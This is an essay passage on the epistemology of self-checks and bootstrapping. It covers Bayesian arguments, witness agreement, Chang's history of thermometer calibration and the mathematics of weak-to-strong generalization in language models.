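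A further way out is to hold that people can always tell when they lack justification. If the king ended the evening without justification for believing the rumour, he could notice this. He also knows that he would have justification if the rumour were true, so he could conclude that it is false, which the second condition rules out. He must therefore end the evening with justification for the rumour whether it is true or not. But he could have worked all this out before Giacomo spoke. Someone who has justification for thinking that he will soon have justification for a claim seems to have that justification already, and by the first condition the king doesn't.

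Titelbaum concludes that anyone who wants to avoid both scepticism and no-lose investigations must give up either closure or externalism. Externalists can't accept that people always notice when justification is missing, because they think justification can depend on things people aren't aware of. He proves that each of these options works, but offers only an informal argument that there are no others.

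This fits the gauge calculation well. Two kings who hear the same stories, one from a real ladies' man and one from an impostor, have the same evidence to put into Bayes' rule. An externalist who says that only one of them has gained justification relies on a difference that neither king can use. The externalist may be right that the first king's beliefs are more often true, but that greater accuracy doesn't give the king the reason he wanted.

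### Faults that predict the same evidence

The five-day test raised the probability that Roxanne's gauge was biased. White (2006) made a similar observation about the senses in *Problems for Dogmatism*. He was criticizing dogmatism, James Pryor's version of the view of perception that Alston had relied on. According to dogmatists, if a table looks red to someone who has no reason to suspect a trick, she may believe that it is red without first having justification for ruling out that it is a white table under red lights.

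Suppose that before she looks, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the table is red, a 5% chance that it is white with red lights shining on it, and a 75% chance that it will look some other colour. She looks, and it appears red. She can now rule out the third possibility, which leaves an 80% chance that the table is red and a 20% chance that it is white under red lights. Her confidence that it is not a white table under red lights has fallen from 95% to 80%.

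This always happens with a trick that would make the table look red. Write $S$ for the trick and $E$ for the table's looking red. Since $S$ guarantees $E$,

$$P(S\mid E)=\frac{P(S)}{P(E)}\ge P(S).$$

Looking therefore can't make the trick less probable. And if the table is red, there is no trick, so she can't be more confident that it is red than that there is no trick. Together these points imply that if she is 80% sure after looking that the table is red, she must have been at least 80% sure before looking that there was no trick. White concludes that she needed independent justification for ruling out the trick. McBride's *A Puzzle for Dogmatism* (2017) raises the same difficulty for the argument from "the table is red" to "it isn't white with red lights shining on it", since the person looking seems to need a warrant for the conclusion before she looks.

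Dogmatists have tried several replies, one of which is to change the logic. Smith (2017), in *Intuitionistic probability and the Bayesian objection to dogmatism*, states the underlying result generally: learning that one part of a conjunction is true raises the probability of the whole and lowers the probability of its negation. David Jehle and Brian Weatherson observed that this fails in intuitionistic probability theory, where the probabilities of a statement and its negation don't have to add up to 1, so the trick can become more probable without its denial becoming less probable. This reply works formally, but few people would revise logic to keep a theory of perception.

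Peter Kung made a more appealing reply in 2010. Suppose you don't know how a card game works, so you treat its possible outcomes as equally likely. Later you learn the rules and find that the outcomes are equally likely. Your probabilities haven't changed, but you now have a reason for them. So evidence can give someone a reason to believe something without raising its probability. If Kung is right, a person may need to be fairly confident in advance that there is no trick, but not need any justification for that confidence. Moretti's *In defence of dogmatism* also denies that White has found a conflict between dogmatism and Bayes' rule.

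Kung's distinction is good, but it doesn't help with the gauge. The card player learned the rules of the game, whereas Roxanne learns nothing about her float arm from readings that a bent arm would also produce. Titelbaum thinks dogmatism doesn't permit no-lose investigations, at least by people who know the theory, because someone who doesn't seem to see a hand can tell that she doesn't. White's inequality still applies, so a person can't use an observation to argue against a fault that would have guaranteed it.

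### Conclusions that come back as evidence

Roxanne's conclusion violates Bayes' rule, but the rule alone doesn't show how she reached it. Suppose she starts with the same three possibilities as before, believes whatever the gauge indicates, and treats each fuel level as if she had seen it for herself. A perfectly reliable gauge would match the true level five days running with probability 1, a random gauge with probability $(1/4)^5$, or about one in a thousand, and a biased gauge with probability 0. If she enters five matches into Bayes' rule as observations, the probability that her gauge is reliable jumps from 0.50 to 0.9995. The arithmetic is correct, but she inferred the matches from the gauge and never observed them.

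Jonathan Weisberg proposed a rule against this in *Bootstrapping in General* (2010), which he called No Feedback. It concerns starting premises $P_1$ to $P_m$, intermediate conclusions $L_1$ to $L_n$, and a final conclusion $C$. The argument for $C$ is defeated if:

1. the reasoner infers $L_1$ to $L_n$ from $P_1$ to $P_m$;
2. she infers $C$ from $L_1$ to $L_n$ (and possibly some of $P_1$ to $P_m$) by an argument whose power to justify depends on making $C$ at least $x$ probable; and
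3. $P_1$ to $P_m$ don't make $C$ at least $x$ probable without the help of $L_1$ to $L_n$.

In Roxanne's case, the premises are the needle positions, the intermediate conclusions are the fuel levels, and the final conclusion is that the gauge is reliable. The needle positions alone don't make that conclusion probable, and the fuel levels can't add support because she inferred them from the needle positions.

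Weisberg compared her mistake to generalising from a small or biased sample. He thinks she misused induction, so the case isn't a special problem for reliabilists, who can ban bad inductions just as everyone else can. He also showed that people can make the same mistake with a source they already know to be reliable, as Barnett's Charles did when he convinced himself that his barometer was perfect. So requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they use it wouldn't prevent bootstrapping.

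The rule allows the five-day test. The readings themselves, together with the knowledge that nobody added fuel, raise the probability that the gauge is reliable, and Roxanne doesn't have to infer how much fuel was in the tank.

In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp (2013) thought that Weisberg's blanket rejection of this type of reasoning was unwarranted and unwelcome. They argued that some fairly modest restrictions would stop the case against reliabilism while saving other bootstrapping arguments. They took these restrictions from an older debate in the philosophy of science about Clark Glymour's *Theory and Evidence* (1980).

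Glymour used "bootstrap" in a different sense from Vogel, to mean testing one part of a theory with the help of other parts. Douven and Meijs (2006), in *Bootstrap confirmation made quantitative*, define the idea for a theory made up of several hypotheses. The evidence must be consistent with the theory, and each hypothesis must meet three conditions. First, the evidence confirms the hypothesis given some other part of the theory. Second, different evidence would have counted against the hypothesis given that same part. Third, the actual evidence does not count against the hypothesis given any part of the theory. Douven and Meijs admit that Glymour's book leaves room for other readings.

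In a stronger version, called macho-bootstrapping, a hypothesis can be used in its own test. Suppose a chemist thinks that pressure times volume divided by temperature is constant for a sample of gas, but doesn't know the constant. She measures 1 atmosphere, 24 litres and 300 kelvin. Assuming her hypothesis, she calculates that the constant is 0.08. Then she squeezes the gas to 12 litres at the same temperature and uses the hypothesis to calculate the constant again. If the pressure is now 2 atmospheres, she gets 0.08 again. But a pressure of 1.5 atmospheres would give 0.06 and refute the hypothesis, even though she used it to calculate both values.

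Roxanne also uses her hypothesis in testing it, but no needle position could have produced a mismatch. Glymour's requirement excludes her notebook but allows the chemist's test, which is a good reason to think that using a hypothesis in its own test isn't always a mistake.

The requirement is too weak on its own, though. The five-day test could have failed, but it did nothing to separate a reliable gauge from a biased one. Glymour's account had other problems too, and *The Irrelevance of Bootstrapping*, by Christensen, criticised both the original and Glymour's revised version. Such accounts can treat irrelevant evidence as confirmation. For example, a theory might hold that Roxanne's aunt is in Paris, and that the needle points to "full" on Monday if and only if her aunt is in Paris. If the needle does point to "full" on Monday, the reading and the second hypothesis together confirm that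 the aunt is in Paris, and a different reading would have counted against it, even though a fuel gauge reading is obviously not evidence of where anyone's aunt is.

There is no reason to believe the second hypothesis. Glymour's account was qualitative, so it could show that evidence confirmed a theory but not by how much. Douven and Meijs extended it to degrees of confirmation. Using probabilities, Roxanne can see that a "full" reading would be just as probable if her aunt were somewhere else, so she can ignore the reading when judging where her aunt is. The same comparison applies to any self-check. The check must have been more likely to fail if the particular fault one is worried about were present, not merely capable of failing.

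### Depending on a source without going in a circle

Tomoji Shogenji had already used probability to defend some self-checks in *Self-Dependent Justification Without Circularity* (2000). Harold Brown had argued in 1993 that some arguments that use a source to establish its own reliability are circular but legitimate. Shogenji thought instead that many such arguments, when stated properly, are ordinary cases of evidence raising the probability of a hypothesis and aren't circular.

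Whether a self-check raises a probability depends on what one takes the evidence to be. Suppose a woman looks at her kitchen, shuts her eyes for a moment, and looks again. If she reasons that there was a table there, that her eyes showed her a table, and that they were therefore right, she is doing what Roxanne did. But she can start from the fact that her eyes gave her nearly the same image twice, without assuming that either image is accurate. If her eyes worked, and nobody moved the furniture while they were shut, she would expect the images to match. If her eyes produced images at random, a match would be very unlikely. So the match raises the probability that her eyes work, by the same rule that applies to any other evidence.

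This convincingly answers the general charge that a source can never provide evidence of its own reliability. The readings in Roxanne's five-day test provide such evidence in the same way. But the argument also depends on the woman remembering the first report and believing that things in a kitchen don't move by themselves within a few seconds. She may well have learned that by looking on earlier occasions.

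The argument, like Goldman's point about inconsistent beliefs, doesn't help with systematic error. To rule out such an error, the woman needs a report that would be different if the error were present. She may not be able to get one by sight, but she can walk across the room and check by touching the table.

### When witnesses agree

Touch and sight agree about the table, and people usually take such agreement as a sign of truth. BonJour argued in 1985 that it can be such a sign even if none of the reports deserves any trust by itself. In his example, if enough witnesses tell the same story without having talked to one another, the best explanation seems to be that the story is true.

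Michael Huemer showed in 1997 that this is wrong on the usual understanding of independence. Witnesses are independent in this sense if, once one settles whether the story is true, hearing one of them tell it makes it neither more nor less likely that the next will. Their likelihood ratios then multiply:

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times \ell_1\times \ell_2\times\cdots\times \ell_n .$$

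If a witness deserves no trust, he is as likely to tell the story when it is false as when it is true, so his likelihood ratio is 1. The combined ratio for a thousand such witnesses is also 1.

But very little trust is enough. Suppose that one of ten people committed a robbery, and the police have no idea which. Each witness names the right person only 20% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. A witness names John with probability 0.2 if he is guilty, and with probability 0.8/9, or about 0.089, if he isn't. The odds of his guilt start at 1 to 9, and each independent witness who names him multiplies them by the ratio of these probabilities, 2.25. One such witness raises the probability of his guilt from 0.10 to 0.20, three raise it to 0.56, and five raise it to 0.86, although each is wrong four times out of five. If each had been right only 10% of the time, no better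 than guessing, the probability would have stayed at 0.10.

This settles a question that the coherentists left open about beliefs that simply come to people, such as the belief that it is raining. When such beliefs are independent in this sense, their agreement can make them much more credible if each already deserves a little trust, but it adds nothing if they deserve none.

Coherentists can still question the definition of independence. One can split a message into two strings of digits that reveal nothing separately but give the whole message together. So reports that are individually worthless can be informative together if they are related in the right way. In a 2011 paper, Huemer himself judged his result less damaging to coherentism than he had supposed, because coherentists don't have to accept the strict kind of independence it assumes. But someone who relies on such a relation has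 to know what it is, and the reports don't contain that information.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Erik Olsson in *Against Coherence* (2005), showed that no measure of coherence guarantees that a more coherent set of reports is more probable, even if the witnesses are independent, each deserves some trust and all else is equal. To see why, take two sets of three reports, each with a 10% chance, before anyone testifies, that all three are true. Set A also has a 30% chance that exactly one report is false and a 60% chance that all three are. Set B has a 10% chance that exactly one is false and an 80% chance that exactly two are.

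If a witness is five times as likely to give one of these reports when it is true as when it is false, the probability that all three are true rises to 0.61 for set A and 0.66 for set B. If a witness is only twice as likely, the probability rises to 0.31 for A and 0.29 for B. Which set is more probable depends on how reliable the witnesses are, so a detective who doesn't know their reliability can't tell which set deserves more confidence just from how well the reports fit together.

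Shared error does far more damage. Suppose there is a small chance that the five witnesses who named John were all repeating one person's story, and that this person, like the others, names the right suspect 20% of the time.

| Chance that all five had one source | Probability that John is guilty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.38 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.22 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.20 |
| Certain | 0.20 |

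A 0.1% chance that the witnesses share a source removes more than half of the gain, and a 1% chance removes almost all of it. Five bad witnesses hardly ever name the same man independently, but they always do if they are repeating one story. So if they agree, a shared source can become the best explanation even if it seemed unlikely at first. Someone who initially gave it a probability of 0.1% should now give it about 73%.

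The same thing happens if Roxanne replaces her dipstick with a second dial wired to the same float. If the float arm is bent, both dials read one mark too high, so they agree with probability 0.95 whether the gauge is reliable or biased. After the five-day test she was 65% sure that her gauge was reliable. She should still be 65% sure when the second dial agrees, whereas agreement with the dipstick raised her to 97%. Two dials that agree look just as impressive as a dial and a dipstick that agree, so she has to find out how the dials are wired to know how much their agreement should raise her confidence.

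## How thermometers were improved without a true thermometer

Roxanne could borrow a dipstick, but the people who developed the thermometer between about 1600 and 1900 had no existing instrument that already gave true temperatures. Thermometers still became much better, and Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, explained how in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

Hasok Chang recalls in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'* that his book began when he asked how anyone knows that a thermometer is correct, and got stuck. A mercury thermometer is right between its marks only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. To check this, one would plot the volume of mercury against the true temperature and look for a straight line, but finding the true temperature requires a thermometer one already trusts. Physicists could use a good theory of heat to work out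 how mercury expands, but they need thermometers to establish one.

The choice of liquid makes a large difference to a thermometer's readings. Suppose a maker fills one thermometer with mercury, one with alcohol and one with water, marks each at 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, and divides the space between the marks into equal degrees. When the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads 44 and the water 26, according to *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture slides on Chang's book. At most one can be right, and the maker can't tell which from the readings.

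### From skin to steam

People first judged temperature by touch. They noticed that a column of liquid rose when they felt warmer, and so came to believe that its rise had something to do with heat. A thermoscope shows which of two things is warmer, but not by how much. Early thermoscopes used air. Around 1650, members of an academy in Florence sealed coloured alcohol in a thin glass tube. According to World History Encyclopedia's *The Thermometer & the Scientific Revolution*, this design had replaced the older one by the end of the century.

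The new instruments' readings sometimes conflicted with what people felt. Isaac (2019) points out in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* that caves feel warmer in winter than in summer, but a thermoscope shows the opposite. People sided with the thermoscope, although they had first trusted it because it agreed with their sensations. That was reasonable, because sensations also conflict with each other. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into a bucket of lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. Anyone who assumes that the water has a single temperature can conclude, without any instrument, that sensation is sometimes wrong. The thermoscope gives one reading for the bucket. Chang thinks a new standard should agree with the old one as far as is plausible, but that people may trust the new one over the old in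 particular cases.

To put numbers on a thermoscope, makers needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman kept his own standards without reference to anyone else's. Over the years people proposed snow, candle flames, the hottest day of summer, melting butter, human blood and the cellars of the Paris Observatory. An investigator can test such proposals with a thermoscope by checking whether the liquid returns to the same mark each time. This test doesn't assume that the liquid expands evenly as it warms, but it does require that the instrument itself hasn't changed.

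Boiling water did badly on this test. According to Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, when the Royal Society set up a committee on thermometers in 1776, even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit in their readings of water's boiling point. Differences in air pressure explained part of this, so the committee recommended a standard pressure. But the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc had found that removing dissolved air also changed the temperature at which water boiled. After he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the air, the water reached 112.2°C before it boiled. In 1812 Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel but at 100.0°C in a metal one.

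Henry Cavendish, a member of the committee, proposed holding the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. This worked well, and in 1842 François Marcet found that when water boiled at over 105°C, the steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100°C. Around 1880, John Aitken showed that dust-free steam can cool below its usual condensing temperature without turning to water. The steam point had seemed fixed because ordinary air is nearly always dusty, and nobody had thought to filter it. Chang calls such luck "serendipitous" (quoted in the NYU slides).

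### Numbers between the marks

Two fixed points define 0 and 100 on a temperature scale, but they don't determine where 50 falls. In 1772 De Luc tried to find the temperatures in between by mixing water. Mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water without losing heat should give a temperature exactly halfway between them. De Luc used a scale of 80 degrees and compared the readings of thermometers filled with different liquids with the calculated temperatures of his mixtures. At a calculated 40.0, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. He concluded that mercury was naturally suited to thermometers.

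De Luc had replaced an unproved assumption about mercury with one about water, that it takes the same amount of heat to warm water by each successive degree. John Dalton denied this in 1808 and argued that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy's theory of 1803 implied that they were cooler. Both men thought of heat as a fluid called caloric, an idea physicists later abandoned. An experimenter could have settled the question by measuring how much heat water needs at each temperature, but only with a thermometer he already trusted.

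### Regnault's comparison of thermometers of the same type

In the 1840s the French experimenter Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agree with each other, setting aside the question of which fluid expands evenly. He marked each instrument at the same two fixed points, then compared their readings at other temperatures. Chang calls the requirement that such thermometers agree "comparability". It rests on the principle that a thing can have only one temperature at a time, so if two thermometers give different readings in the same bath, at least one is wrong.

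| Instruments compared | What Regnault varied | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury thermometers | The kind of glass | 6.5°C, near 350°C |
| Air thermometers | The density of the air | 0.3°C, near 340°C |
| Air and sulphurous acid gas | The gas | 3°C, near 320°C |

Mercury thermometers disagreed with one another because different kinds of glass expand differently when heated. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer in ordinary glass read 354.0°C and one in crystal read 360.5°C. Regnault concluded that above 100°C he could trust only the air thermometer.

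Regnault's air thermometer contained some air in thin connecting tubes, and he measured the temperature of that air with mercury thermometers, the type he was discrediting. Chang defends this on the grounds that the tubes held so little air that an error there could hardly affect the result, and that mercury thermometers agreed well with air thermometers between 0 and 100°C. The defence works because it shows that any error the circularity introduced would be small compared with the 6.5 degrees that separated the mercury thermometers.

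But Regnault hadn't shown that air expands evenly. If air at every density expanded unevenly in the same way, his thermometers would still have agreed, just as a constant offset disappeared when Roxanne subtracted one gauge reading from another. Gay-Lussac and Dalton had found in 1802 that all gases expand by the same fraction for the same rise in temperature, but that doesn't show that air expands evenly either, since all gases could expand unevenly in the same way. So Regnault had a good reason to reject mercury at high temperatures but a much weaker reason to think that air gave true temperatures.

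He was also lucky to get a clear result. Chang notes that several types of thermometer might have passed the test but disagreed with each other, or none might have passed.

### Thomson's absolute scale

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, admired Regnault's results but wanted a definition of temperature that didn't depend on any particular substance, such as air or mercury. His 1848 paper *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* called the air scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". The French engineer Sadi Carnot had argued in 1824 that the work a perfect heat engine gets from a unit of heat depends only on the temperatures the heat passes between. Thomson therefore defined his degrees so that a unit of heat falling by one degree would always do the same amount of work. On this scale, 200° by the air thermometer became about 180°.

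Carnot had assumed that heat passes through an engine undiminished, like water over a mill wheel. By 1851 the experiments of James Joule had convinced Thomson that an engine turns some of the heat into work. In 1854 he proposed a new definition, in which the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat a perfect engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other:

$$\frac{T_1}{T_2}=\frac{Q_1}{Q_2}.$$

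Saslow's *A History of Thermodynamics* explains that Thomson's first scale was a logarithmic function of the temperature an ideal gas would show. So Thomson corrected the definition of what thermometers were supposed to measure, as well as their readings.

Nobody can build a perfect engine, but a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would read absolute temperature exactly, and real gases are close to ideal. Joule and Thomson forced gases through a narrow opening and measured the slight change in temperature, which an ideal gas wouldn't show. From this they calculated that the air thermometer was always accurate to within half a degree between 0 and 300°C.

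They had to use ordinary thermometers for this too. A later method, which Chang credits to Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier (1887), makes the circularity explicit. For a real gas with pressure $p$ and volume $v$,

$$pv=(1-\varphi)RT,\qquad \varphi=0.001173\,\frac{p}{p_0}\left(\frac{T_0}{T}\right)^3,$$

where $R$ is a constant, $p_0$ is standard pressure and $T_0$ is the absolute temperature of melting ice. The small number $\varphi$ measures how far the gas departs from the ideal. To find $T$ one needs $\varphi$, and to find $\varphi$ one needs $T$. The way out is to use the air thermometer's reading for $T$ at first, calculate $\varphi$, correct the reading, and start again with the corrected value. If a constant-pressure air thermometer at standard pressure reads 300°C, the first round raises this by about 0.2 degrees, and the second round changes the result by less than a ten-thousandth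 of a degree.

The procedure settles so quickly because a small mistake in $T$ hardly affects $\varphi$. That doesn't show that it settles on the right value. If the coefficient were twice as large, the procedure would settle almost as fast, but on a correction of 0.4 degrees. The coefficient comes from experiments on gases, and repeating the procedure would not reveal a mistake in it. According to the NYU slides, Chang also asks that the corrections get smaller for every gas and that thermometers filled with different gases end up giving the same temperature. Different gases need different corrections, so the thermometers could easily disagree.

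### Epistemic iteration

Chang calls this kind of process epistemic iteration. He defines it as the creation of "successive stages of knowledge, each building on the preceding one", to better achieve certain epistemic goals, such as precision.

A problem that Daniel Fahrenheit faced shows how such improvement can work. He wanted to know the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, but the mixing vessel warmed or cooled the mixture. To prevent this, he needed to bring the vessel to the mixture's final temperature beforehand, but that was the temperature he was trying to find. Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two fluids, measuring the mixture, then bringing the vessel to the measured temperature and repeating the experiment with fresh fluids.

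Suppose the mixture would settle at 60° if the vessel had no effect, and the vessel absorbs a tenth as much heat per degree as the mixture. If the vessel starts at 50°, the experimenter measures 59.1° the first time, 59.9° the second and 59.99° the third. Each round divides the error due to the vessel by eleven, and the experimenter doesn't need to know the answer or anything about the vessel. But if his thermometer always reads two degrees too high, his measurements will approach 62° instead, because repeating the measurement with a new mixture corrects only the vessel's error.

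Chang distinguishes two kinds of progress. In enrichment, people keep what they have and improve it, as when they added numbers to the thermoscope. In self-correction, an inquiry leads people to change the beliefs it started from, as when they used thermoscopes to correct the sensations on which they had based the instruments. Chang's example is his scratched glasses, through which he can see well enough to notice the scratches.

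Chang calls his general view progressive coherentism. As Isaac explains it, scientific knowledge has no independent foundation, and scientists judge a way of measuring by standards internal to their practice. But they can use the same standards to show that a new way is better. Chang borrows Neurath's image of a boat rebuilt at sea, though he thinks coherentism works better as an account of progress than of justification. He accepts that iteration can lead nowhere. He thinks alchemy, if it means making gold or a medicine for eternal life, turned out to be a dead end.

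### What agreement between instruments shows

Chang judges progress by epistemic virtues such as consistency, precision, scope and simplicity. He thinks scientists can't use truth as a standard, because they have no way of comparing their results with it. If people can assess progress, he writes, "it cannot mean closer approach to the truth" (quoted in the NYU slides). When successive measurements converge, he takes this to show that scientists have something stable to build on.

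This is right about what scientists can use as a test, but a measurement can become more accurate even if nobody can tell. At 300°C, Regnault's air thermometer was within half a degree of the absolute scale that Thomson defined later, while his mercury thermometers read higher than the air thermometer, by about six degrees in crystal and one degree in ordinary glass. Chang could reply that the absolute scale is just another standard that scientists adopted. But Thomson and Joule didn't define absolute temperature as whatever the air thermometer reads, so the air thermometer could have turned out to be far off.

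Isaac accepts that scientists improve measurements through a circular process, and argues that this is compatible with realism. He thinks successful measurements reveal fixed points in the world and the distances between them, such as how far the freezing point of oxygen lies from the boiling point of water. These points and distances would survive even if physicists completely changed their theory of heat.

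His first argument is that methods based on different assumptions often give the same value. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin estimated the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance from the random jiggling of small grains in a fluid. Robert Millikan got a similar value from the electric charge on oil drops, where that jiggling interfered with the measurement. Others used the glow of hot bodies or the blue of the sky. The agreement between these methods couldn't test whether matter consists of particles, because they all assumed it does, but it could test the number, which none of them assumed.

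His second argument concerns precision. Once scientists commit themselves to numbers, they can bring repeated measurements closer together only if the world is stable enough. Regnault couldn't remove the difference between 354.0 and 360.5 by changing a definition, as biologists can when an animal doesn't fit the definition of a rodent.

The second argument shows less than Isaac wants, because he counts a measurement as precise if repeating it gives the same result, and a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high can meet that standard. So the case for realism depends mainly on agreement between different methods. The theorems about witnesses show that such agreement is much weaker evidence if there is even a small chance that the methods share an error.

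People may also select instruments because they agree with one another. The world's official time is a weighted average of many atomic clocks, and clocks that stayed closer to earlier averages get more weight. A clock that was right when the others were wrong would lose influence. Isaac replies that nobody can make the clocks agree by decree, and that the people who run the system also check them against caesium atoms, which define the second. The caesium check is the better answer, because clocks could drift together and still agree closely.

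Something similar happened when investigators tried to measure the heat of furnaces. In 1782 the potter Josiah Wedgwood devised a scale based on how much pieces of clay shrink when fired. He put the melting point of cast iron at 17,977°F. Others preferred methods such as measuring the expansion of platinum or the amount of ice that a hot object melted. Chang thinks each of these was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with one another. They agreed only roughly, with values for cast iron from about 1,600 to 3,500°F, but these were all much closer than Wedgwood's to the modern value of 2,100 to 2,190°F.

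Rough agreement could also mislead, as early measurements of antimony's melting point show. In a table reproduced in the NYU slides, the early values, apart from those from clay, lie between 809 and 942°F, and three are within a degree of 810, but the modern value is 1167°F. It is unclear whether the investigators worked independently, so several methods may have made similar errors, or the investigators may have relied on one another's results.

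A blog post, *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, explains that if instruments that work in different ways agree, they are probably responding to one underlying cause. A footnote adds that they might instead be responding to different properties that happen to vary together in the conditions people have tried. The evidence for a single cause is therefore stronger if the instruments differ more and agree over a wider range of conditions. The steam point shows why the range matters, since many experimenters had agreed about it but had all worked in dusty air.

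### Why this loop was constructive

The investigators chose the liquids, the glass and the fixed points, but they didn't control the readings. Regnault's procedure, unlike Roxanne's notebook, could therefore produce readings that didn't match.

Scientists also used several types of instrument. In the 1730s the explorer Johann Gmelin recorded −120°F in Siberia and praised his thermometer for not being subject to the deceptions of the senses, but the mercury in it had frozen. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, which turns a difference in temperature into an electric current. The thermocouple, which he had compared with an air thermometer, gave −40.5°C, or about −41°F. Six alcohol thermometers, which like the thermocouple keep working when mercury freezes, gave readings within half a degree of that.

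Finally, mercury thermometers failed Regnault's test because he varied the glass, a likely source of error. If he had compared only thermometers made from the same piece of crystal, they might well have agreed with each other at 360.5°C while the air thermometer read 350°C.

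## Mathematical results on learning from one's own or a weaker teacher's answers

Regnault's thermometers could give conflicting readings because the heat in the bath produced each one anew. A computer model that trains on its own answers, or on another model's, gets no new information from the world. Yet such training sometimes makes a model more accurate. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, ask why anyone should expect this, since a well-known theorem seems to rule it out.

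The theorem is the data processing inequality. Write $I(Y;X)$ for the information that some data $X$ carry about the truth $Y$, meaning how much learning $X$ reduces a person's uncertainty about $Y$ on average. If someone computes $Z$ from $X$ without any other access to $Y$, then

$$I(Y;Z)\le I(Y;X).$$

Anyone who has $X$ could do the computation, so the result contains no information about $Y$ that $X$ didn't already contain. This is why no arithmetic on Roxanne's overnight readings could recover the constant offset in her fuel gauge.

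The inequality leaves two ways for a model to improve. One is to use information beyond $X$. A model that trains on someone else's labels has usually already trained on a lot of other text. If $K$ is what it learned from that text, the limit is $I(Y;X,K)$, which may be much larger than $I(Y;X)$. Similarly, a knave's answers on Barnett's island are as informative as a knight's, but only to a visitor who already knows that he is a knave.

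The other way is to make information easier to use. The number 8,051 determines its two prime factors, 83 and 97, but most people would need a while to find them. Writing the factors down adds no information about the number, but it can save someone a lot of work.

### Three teachers who are right 70% of the time

The teacher is the model that supplies the labels, and the student is the model that trains on them. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a stronger student becomes more accurate than its weaker teacher. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2023 that this happens quite often with language models, and most of the theory is an attempt to explain it.

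Whether a student becomes more accurate than its teacher depends on how the teacher's mistakes are distributed. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of mushroom, each either edible or poisonous. The student can tell the kinds apart in photographs but can learn only one label for each kind, so it adopts the label the teacher gave most often. A careless teacher knows all ten kinds but mislabels a random 30% of the photographs. A misinformed teacher is always right about seven kinds and always wrong about the other three. Both teachers are right 70% of the time.

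| Labelled photographs of each kind | Student of the careless teacher | Student of the misinformed teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 70% |
| 25 | 98% | 70% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 70% |

The first student improves because it knows, independently of the labels, which photographs show the same kind of mushroom, and because it can't copy the teacher exactly. A student that could memorise a separate label for every photograph would reproduce all of the careless teacher's labels, including the mistakes.

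The second student's answers match every label it was trained on. As with a bent float arm, someone who looked only at the photographs and labels would find no inconsistency, because a perfect teacher would have given the same labels if those three kinds had the opposite property.

A student can also do worse than its teacher. Suppose a third teacher is always right about six kinds but right on only a quarter of the photographs of the other four. It is also right 70% of the time ($0.6+0.4\times 0.25$). But its student adopts the majority label for each kind, which is wrong for those four, so the student is right only 60% of the time.

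### The misfit inequality

The careless teacher's student disagrees with 30% of the teacher's labels and is right whenever it disagrees. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student improves on its teacher by at least as much as it disagrees with the teacher.

Their result is about questions whose answers are numbers. Let $f(x)$ be the true answer to question $x$, $w(x)$ the weak teacher's answer and $s(x)$ the student's. The distance between two sets of answers is their average squared difference, $d(g,h)=\mathbb{E}[(g(x)-h(x))^2]$. So $d(w,f)$ is the teacher's error and $d(s,f)$ is the student's. Charikar and colleagues call $d(s,w)$, the distance between student and teacher, the misfit. They assume that:

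1. the functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two of them is also in the set;
2. the true function $f$ is in the set;
3. training finds the function in the set that is closest to the teacher's.

Then

$$d(s,f)\le d(w,f)-d(s,w).$$

To prove this, start from the student's function and move a small fraction $t$ of the way towards the truth. By the first two conditions, the student could have learned the resulting function, $s+t(f-s)$. By the third, that function can't be closer to the teacher than $s$ is:

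$$d(s,w)\le d(s,w)+2t\,\mathbb{E}[(s-w)(f-s)]+t^2d(s,f).$$

Cancelling $d(s,w)$, dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ shrink to zero gives $\mathbb{E}[(s-w)(f-s)]\ge 0$. Now split the difference between truth and teacher into two steps, $f-w=(f-s)+(s-w)$, and square it:

$$d(w,f)=d(s,f)+d(s,w)+2\,\mathbb{E}[(s-w)(f-s)].$$

The last term isn't negative, so the teacher's error is at least the sum of the other two distances, which is the inequality. It is a version of Pythagoras's theorem for a triangle whose angle at the student is at least 90 degrees.

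If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18. Averaging Roxanne's overnight readings is an example, because the average is the single number closest to all of them. If the tremble contributes 0.12 to the readings' average squared error and the constant offset contributes 0.18, the average has a squared error of 0.18.

A student can have a lower squared error than its teacher and still give more wrong answers. Suppose the mushroom student can answer with a number between 0 and 1, and the third teacher has shown it many photographs. For each of the four difficult kinds, it learns to give the right label a weight of 0.25. Its squared error is 0.225, which is lower than the teacher's 0.30 by exactly the misfit of 0.075. But if it has to choose one label, it chooses wrongly for all four kinds, and its accuracy falls from 70% to 60%.

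The inequality also shows why repeating the procedure doesn't help. If the first student teaches a second student of the same type, the second can copy it perfectly, so both the misfit and the gain are zero. For a longer chain of models to keep improving, each step has to add something new. In iterated amplification, this is supposed to come from the extra work that the overseer does with copies of the model.

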